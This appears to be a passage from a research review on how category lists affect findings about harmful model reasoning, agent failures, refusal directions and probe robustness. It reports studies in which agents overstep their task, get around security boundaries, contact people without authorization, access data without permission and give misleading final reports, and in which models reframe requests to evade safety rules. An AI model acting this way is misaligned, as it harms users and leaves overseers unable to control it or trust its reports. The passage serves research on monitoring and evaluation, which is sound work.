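*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much finer scheme to study how models arrive at harmful answers. It divides the written reasoning of four open models into sentences and gives each sentence one of 16 labels. In "constraint reframing", a model redescribes a request so that a safety rule no longer seems to apply. In "performative safety", it adds a warning while still providing harmful content. Other labels cover assuming that the user has good intentions, breaking a harmful task into steps, and suggesting ways to avoid detection. A judge that sees only the harmful final answer would treat all of these as the same failure.

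The scheme came from a close reading of 691 sentences in 13 pieces of reasoning. Two groups of human annotators agreed fairly well on the labels, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labeled all 56,931 sentences. Kakkar and colleagues cite the similar label frequencies in the human and machine sets as evidence of quality. This evidence is weak, because two annotators can use every label equally often and still disagree about individual sentences.

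Some labels depend on what the model does later. The sentence "This activity is illegal" counts as risk acknowledgment if the model then refuses, but as performative safety if it goes on to help. Researchers therefore can't use these labels to show that performative safety leads to harmful answers, because its definition already includes a harmful answer. The dataset contains only reasoning that earlier annotators judged at least partly harmful, so researchers can't use it to measure how often reframing occurs in reasoning that ends safely.

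Kakkar and colleagues found that existing monitors did much worse as the labels became finer, but additional training helped substantially. Some of the decline is unavoidable because the accuracy of random guessing falls from 50% with two equally common labels to 6% with 16.

### Building a list from transcripts

Researchers who don't know which failures to expect can start from transcripts instead of a category list. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied what AI agents do when they encounter ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that won't load, and called unsafe behavior in this situation an accidental meltdown. In one early trial, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it downloaded every text file from that person's public code repositories. One contained a safety benchmark with requests about bioweapons, and OpenAI blocked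 the account the agent was using. Someone listing hazards in advance would be unlikely to include this one.

The team developed its categories in five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 mini summarized each transcript and tagged actions relevant to security, privacy, safety or deception, including harmless ones.
2. GPT-5.5 grouped the tags into candidate categories and wrote criteria for what belonged in each.
3. Experts reviewed the categories over three rounds, merging some and separating others.
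4. GPT-5.4 mini labeled transcripts with the provisional list. After experts checked the labels, the team broadened one category and split another in two.
5. The team fixed the list and used it to label the transcripts for the final results.

The final list has 13 behaviors in five types. Of 2,000 runs with simulated errors, 1,297 (65%) included at least one behavior of medium or high severity. Agents disclosed about half of these behaviors in their final reports to users.

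The team's main model was GPT-5, which it ran in four agent systems, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. Each system had 228 runs with the same mix of errors. Adding up the published counts of medium- and high-severity behaviors by type gives:

| Type (number of behaviors) | Claw Code | Codex | Magentic-One | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope overreach (4) | 43 | 50 | 90 | 158 |
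| Misleading reporting (1) | 5 | 94 | 3 | 8 |
| Unauthorized outreach (1) | 10 | 55 | 16 | 111 |
| Boundary subversion (5) | 100 | 44 | 108 | 62 |
| Unauthorized access and disclosure (2) | 23 | 26 | 59 | 43 |
| Total | 181 | 269 | 276 | 382 |

The grouping changes the ranking here too. Codex did slightly better than Magentic-One by total count, but about twice as badly (37 against 19) when the five types are weighted equally, using the average count per behavior within each type. Codex produced most of the misleading reports, and that type contains only one behavior, so it has little influence on the total but gets a fifth of the weight when types count equally. HAL had the most meltdown behaviors overall but the second fewest that weakened security boundaries.

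Five of the 13 behaviors became steadily more common in newer and larger GPT models, a pattern that a single failure rate could have hidden. All five involved either searching beyond the task or getting around security boundaries, both of which require some technical skill.

When Jha and colleagues checked the labels, experts and the automatic labeler agreed on 96.5% of behavior labels in a sample of 260. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from another developer, agreed 82% of the time on whether a transcript contained a meltdown, so the results depend somewhat on the labeler.

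The list's completeness is less certain. The labeler could flag unsafe behavior that fit no category, but it did so in only 0.05% of pilot transcripts and never in the final evaluation. These low rates suggest that the list covers the unsafe behavior of GPT-5, whose transcripts were used to create it. They are weaker evidence for the other models, because a labeler with 13 detailed categories may assign an unfamiliar behavior to the nearest one. The process was also partly top-down, because the researchers chose the seven error scenarios and told the first model to look for problems in four areas (security, privacy, safety and deception). They could easily have missed a failure outside those areas.

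### Lists that go out of date

Companies that monitor agents face the same problem continuously, because new transcripts keep arriving. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from the company Rival that groups individual steps of agents' work instead of whole transcripts. The simplest version converts the text of each step into a vector and clusters the vectors. A language model then reads a few examples from each cluster and names the cluster. Users can also define a category by a text pattern, such as a particular error message, or by a written description that a model applies.

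Clustering steps by their text and matching them to written category descriptions can classify the same step differently. An attempt to open a protected file may be worded much like an ordinary file request but match the description of an attempt to exceed permissions. Clustering takes little enough compute to cover every step, but similar text is only a rough guide to similar behavior.

Once a user publishes a list in Taxi, it stays fixed, and any edit creates a new version. New steps go into the existing categories. Dar warns that an old list can distort the picture if agents' behavior has changed. The simple version is especially prone to this because it assigns each new step to the closest cluster, however far away that is. A new behavior will therefore appear as an increase in an old category. Monitoring how far new steps are from their clusters would be one way to detect such behaviors.

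People still influence how fine the categories are when a system revises them automatically. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) describes a system that sorts customer feedback and revises its own categories. The system forms fewer groups if the categories overlap too much, and more if they are too broad or miss too much of the feedback. People set the thresholds for these checks, and the thresholds help determine how many categories the system reports.

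### More information, more categories

The amount of text a model reads can also affect how finely it divides a subject. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to organize research papers into categories and compared the results with those in 72 published surveys. The models received titles and abstracts, either alone or with added summaries or descriptions of each paper's main contributions.

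With the richer input, all three models with reported category counts created more categories. One model's average rose from 16.9 to 21.1 with summaries and to 23.7 with descriptions of contributions. Most models also matched the experts less well. With summaries, Qwen3-Max's adjusted Rand index fell from 0.31 to 0.28, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.30 to 0.27. GPT-5's stayed at 0.28 with summaries and rose to 0.29 with descriptions of contributions.

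The researchers attribute this to extra detail encouraging models to invent narrow categories. To test whether the number of categories mattered, they told GPT-5 to use exactly as many as the experts had, on 15 surveys. Agreement rose from 0.13 to 0.21, so excessive splitting explained part of the mismatch but far from all of it.

A poorer match doesn't necessarily mean a worse list, since there are evidently several reasonable ways to divide a field. On ten of the surveys, two people independently organized the same papers, and their agreement with each other was only 0.23, while the models averaged 0.36 with the experts. The study covers research papers, and its results may not hold for agent transcripts. Still, it suggests that Jha and colleagues could have affected how many categories they found by removing irrelevant text and summarizing each transcript before tagging.

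### Comparing models over time

A fixed list is better for tracking whether models improve. Zeng and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the categories in OpenAI's usage policies and found that the average refusal rate fell from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest. If they had derived new categories from each version's replies, they couldn't have separated a change in the model from a change in the list. Their categories also correspond to written rules, so a company or regulator can trace a low score to a specific requirement. However, the priorities behind a fixed list may change. In January 2024, OpenAI removed military uses from the policy categories that Zeng and colleagues tracked, and the two newest versions refused less than 10% of prompts about such uses. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the list follows the old policy or the new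 one.

Category lists drawn from transcripts are better for finding failures that no policy mentions, but to compare results over time, researchers must relabel old transcripts whenever the list changes. Taxi stores the data separately from the categories, so users can apply any version of the list to any transcripts. Jha and colleagues spent about $1,250 generating transcripts and $141 developing the categories and labeling everything. At those prices, researchers can afford to label the same transcripts with both a fixed list for comparison and a revised one.

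## Testing whether a finding depends on its taxonomy

When two lists of categories lead to different results for the same data, part of the difference may be due to chance. Researchers can estimate how much before asking which list is better.

### Correcting for sampling noise

A direction computed from a few dozen prompts contains random error, which makes two categories look less alike than they are. To measure the error, researchers compute each category's direction twice, from separate samples of its examples. The cosine similarity between the two versions is the category's split-half similarity, *r*. The corrected similarity between two categories is

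corrected similarity = observed similarity / √(*r*₁*r*₂)

If the observed similarity is 0.5 and both split-half similarities are 0.7, the corrected value is 0.71. Psychologists have long used this formula to correct correlations between unreliable tests. It also works for directions because random errors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else. These errors make a direction longer without adding to its dot product with another direction, so they lower similarities within a category and between categories in the same way.

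The formula holds only if the split-half directions are computed from as many examples as the directions in the main comparison. If the 0.7 came from halves of the data and the 0.5 from all of it, the correction would be too large. Doubling the sample would raise the split-half similarity to about 0.82 and lower the corrected value to 0.61.

The errors also have to be independent, so the directions can't share any examples, including comparison examples. Suppose two categories have perpendicular directions, but a researcher subtracts the same small comparison sample from both. If that sample causes half of the error and the split-half similarities are again 0.7, the observed similarity will be 0.15 and the corrected similarity 0.21, although the true similarity is zero.

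In the refusal study by Joad and colleagues, the correction changes the similarities very little. The similarity between the refusal directions for hate speech and help with crimes rises from 0.92 to 0.93, and the similarity between the safety directions from WildGuardMix and CoCoNot rises from 0.66 to 0.68. The samples were not fully independent, since the hate speech category has only 50 prompts and any two samples of 32 must share at least 14. But categories with many more prompts had similar split-half values, so noise probably doesn't explain why the refusal directions differ.

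The correction matters more for Kuli's emotion directions. If surprise has the same split-half similarity as anger (0.65), the correction raises the similarity between their directions from 0.60 to 0.92.

This test can only remove random error, so it leaves the effects of a shared style or source in place.

### Regrouping at random

Any way of splitting the data will produce directions that differ somewhat, so researchers should check whether the real categories differ more than arbitrary ones. They can pool all the examples, randomly divide them into groups of the same sizes as the real categories, recompute the similarities between the groups' directions, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the random groupings have an average similarity as low as that of the real categories, the real categories probably differ by more than chance.

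This doesn't show that the categories differ in behavior, because shuffling also mixes their topics and styles, as in Buchan's comparison with random groups. Shuffling only among prompts with the same topic or source dataset would be a stricter test, but it is impossible if each category comes from its own dataset.

Comparing real labels with shuffled ones also can't show that a model learned the distinction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. In one example, a probe on a randomly initialized BERT model predicted with better than chance accuracy whether film reviews were positive or negative. The real labels could beat shuffled ones here because of vocabulary alone, as with harm directions in the untrained OLMo model. Even when a result beats both baselines, several incompatible explanations may fit the trained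 model equally well.

### Leaving one category out

Researchers can train a probe on every category except one, test it on the category left out, and repeat this for each category. This is useful because a probe trained on all the categories may only be a sum of separate directions, which would not help it detect a category left out of training.

The earlier model of a shared part *g* and specific parts *s*ᵢ shows the difference. If the categories share *g*, a direction pooled over ten of them has a similarity of 0.67 with the eleventh. If they have only specific parts, the similarity is 0. (Both figures assume that the comparison sets add nothing in common.)

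A failure is harder to interpret, because a general direction may still exist, as Ying and colleagues found with sycophantic lies. The labels can also cause a failure. In another of their datasets, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because those statements violated the instruction. A probe trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the probe had evidently learned something about truth, but with the opposite sign.

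Ying and colleagues also tested more directly for directions specific to one kind of truth. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had removed four general directions. New probes trained on one kind of truth remained accurate on that kind but fell toward chance on the others. This is better evidence for category-specific information than failed transfer alone.

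Success can mislead too if the examples in every category share a template, as the lies in *Rift* did.

### Changing the source dataset

Researchers can check for such shortcuts by keeping the category and changing where its examples come from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

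Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe can get the right answer by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the datasets are easy to recognize. But the probe's accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop.

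Part of the drop may have other causes. If only the held-out dataset contains a certain kind of attack, the test changes both the category and the source. The overall AUC also combines scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. Even a single probe's scores can fail to be comparable across datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold for flagging harmful requests, set on one dataset, did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. Researchers should therefore report separately how well a probe ranks new examples and how well its original threshold classifies them.

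A probe that fails on a new dataset may have missed a representation the model has. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted deception probes to a few principal components of the training activations. With the right components, the probes did nearly as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. The directions the unrestricted probes relied on most seemed to encode surface features of the training data.

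Two datasets may also define a category differently. For example, the teams behind WildGuardMix and CoCoNot may have meant different things by "safety".

### Repeating the analysis under several taxonomies

Researchers can vary several choices at once and report every result, a method called multiverse analysis. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced it in psychology, where researchers also make many decisions between collecting data and analyzing them. Researchers list the reasonable options for each decision, discard any combination whose options contradict each other, and run the same analysis on the rest.

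Steegen et al. used the example of a published study of menstrual cycles and religiosity, which reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious (*p* = 0.012). They identified five decisions behind this result, including which days to count as fertile. In the study's first sample, the options for these decisions could be combined consistently in 120 ways, and only seven produced a *p* value below 0.05. In the second sample, 88 of 210 combinations produced a *p* value below 0.05.

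One of the five decisions was a taxonomic one about how to classify women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which could mean either single or in a relationship. For social political attitudes, the effect was significant in nearly all versions that counted these women as single and in none that counted them as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have avoided this ambiguity, and Steegen et al. recommend using multiverse analysis to find such weaknesses.

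A related method, specification curve analysis, sorts the results by size and shows which choices produced each one. This makes it easy to see whether a finding depends on one particular choice.

Steegen et al. acknowledge that choosing the options is subjective, and they set no threshold for calling a result robust. The share of significant results also depends on the options. It was 49% for social political attitudes, but would have been about 73% without the versions that counted the ambiguous group as being in a relationship. The versions also reuse the same data, so their results are not independent pieces of evidence. Which choices change the answer matters more than how many versions give a significant result.

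Researchers who choose a taxonomy before seeing the data still need to test whether their finding depends on it. Steegen et al. point out that preregistration commits researchers to one combination of choices but leaves the results of the others unknown. Short et al. (2026), a recent guide to this kind of testing, notes that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis.

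AI researchers have begun to vary evaluation choices in a similar way. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions for deciding whether replies were harmful. The replies came from six models tested on HarmBench. The measured rate of harmful replies changed by up to 24.2 percentage points, and rewording alone could change it by 20.1. The models' ranking was more stable, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.89, so two versions typically disagreed about one pair of models out of 15. Sensitivity varied by category, from 39.6 points for copyright to zero for harassment. If a benchmark gives copyright more weight, its measured rate of harmful replies will therefore depend more on the judge's instructions.

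*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) also measured noise. A judge model compared two chatbots' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, each run at least twice. Rerunning the default instructions changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 points more than rerunning the two sets of instructions did on average. Asking for a verdict without reasoning changed 41.6%, or 28.2 points more than reruns did, mostly because the judge declared more ties. Without the reruns, Yorke would have mistaken much of the noise for an effect of the instructions.

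Both studies varied the judge's instructions while keeping the same list of categories. A refusal study could vary its taxonomy in a similar way, for instance by combining three lists of refusal types, two comparison sets and two ways of labeling replies. This would give 12 versions, and the researchers should run each one more than once.

### Comparing two taxonomies of the same items

The adjusted Rand index measures how well two taxonomies agree by looking at pairs of items. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the numbers of pairs that each taxonomy puts in the same category, *B* the number that both put together, and *T* the total number of pairs. By chance, one would expect *E* = *P*₁*P*₂/*T* pairs to be together in both. The index is

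(*B* − *E*) / (½(*P*₁ + *P*₂) − *E*)

The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings of the same items agree. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. For example, if one list sorts six topics into financial crime (phishing, forgery, tax evasion) and violence (assault, kidnapping, stalking), it puts six of the 15 possible pairs in the same group.

| Second list | *P*₂ | *B* | Index |
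|---|---|---|---|
| The same two categories | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Financial crime; assault and kidnapping; stalking | 4 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Phishing and forgery; tax evasion and assault; kidnapping and stalking | 3 | 2 | 0.24 |

The middle list never combines topics that the first list separates, but it still scores well below 1 because it is finer. The index therefore mixes differences in how fine the categories are with real conflicts about where the boundaries belong. As Zhang and colleagues point out in their study of research-paper taxonomies, it also treats all errors alike, whether they confuse neighboring categories or distant branches of a hierarchy.

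Joad and colleagues' two clusters of refusal directions match the four groups the researchers started from with an index of 0.63, and the source datasets with an index of 0.30. There are 330 ways to split the eleven directions into clusters of seven and four. Only one of these matches the researchers' groups as well as the real clusters do, while 20 match the datasets at least as well. This favors categories over datasets as an explanation for the clusters, but not decisively, because all four directions in the smaller cluster came from CoCoNot. With so few directions, changing a single label can also change the index a lot. Moving the over-refusal category to the safety group, where its prompts suggest it belongs, raises the index for the researchers' groups from 0.63 to 0.85.

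### Mental abilities from test scores and brain anatomy

Two taxonomies of mental abilities partly agree. In *What do neuroanatomical networks reveal about the ontology of human cognitive abilities?*, Kristanto, Liu and colleagues (2021) used scores on 15 cognitive tasks and brain scans from 838 people. The task scores supported the five abilities psychologists expected: reasoning, knowledge, memory, executive function and mental speed.

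For the other taxonomy, the researchers found the brain areas whose anatomy correlated with performance on each task, such as areas where the cortex was thicker in people who did well. They then grouped tasks by how much these areas overlapped. In 47 of 60 subsamples, this produced three groups. Executive function and mental speed were again separate groups, while reasoning and knowledge merged into one. The two memory tasks joined different groups in different subsamples, so the researchers left them unassigned.

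The adjusted Rand index for the 13 assigned tasks is 0.79. It falls to 0.58 if the two unassigned memory tasks are included, one in the reasoning and knowledge group and the other in mental speed, as the weak links in the full sample suggest. Leaving out items that are hard to classify can therefore make two taxonomies seem to agree more than they do.

### Robustness and shared assumptions

Philosophers of science call agreement among independent methods "robustness", and many treat it as a sign that a finding is real. A classic example is Jean Perrin's early 20th-century argument that atoms exist. He estimated the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance from several unrelated phenomena, including the random motion of small particles in a liquid, and got similar answers. Unrelated errors would be very unlikely to produce such similar estimates.

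The argument is much weaker if the methods share an assumption. Suppose three methods each have a 20% chance of wrongly reporting that two categories share a direction. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But if they use the same benign prompts, and there is a 10% chance that these prompts alone cause the error in all three, the figure rises to almost 11%.

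Kristanto and colleagues' two methods aren't fully independent, because the brain-based groups also rely on the task scores. They reply that two tasks' scores can correlate without much overlap in the brain, and that tasks can overlap in the brain without their scores correlating much. For example, one pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.3 but an overlap of only 0.1, while another had a correlation of 0.15 and an overlap of 0.3. This shows that the brain-based taxonomy doesn't simply copy the other one, but both could still reflect how the researchers scored the tasks. They measured accuracy for every reasoning, knowledge and memory task, and speed for every executive function and mental speed task. The four executive function scores also came from just two tasks, with two conditions each, so it's less surprising that they stayed together.

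Studies of language models often have similar dependencies. For instance, the assistant axis appeared with both a list of roles and a list of traits, but the same language model helped write both lists. Two taxonomies written by different people, with examples from different sources, would provide a stronger test.

### Stating a claim relative to its list

These tests can't remove the dependence on a taxonomy, because researchers always have to choose some list. Even a multiverse analysis needs a list of reasonable taxonomies. But researchers can state their choice in the claim. For example, "one direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests from four collections" is narrower than "refusal has one direction", and finding another direction for refusals of unanswerable questions would not contradict the narrower claim.

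*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal version of this reply. Researchers would declare which questions an explanation should answer and how much weight each gets, what forms the explanation may take, and how they will measure its errors. A behavior taxonomy helps determine the questions and their weights, so two studies with different taxonomies may both be right because they answer different questions.

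A narrow claim may be of little use to a developer whose users make requests that no list covers. Researchers can make such a claim more useful by reporting which changes of category, dataset and grain left the result intact. They can also report quantities that depend less on the list, such as the similarity between two categories. In the earlier example of harm types, lengthening the list increased the number of components but did not change this similarity.
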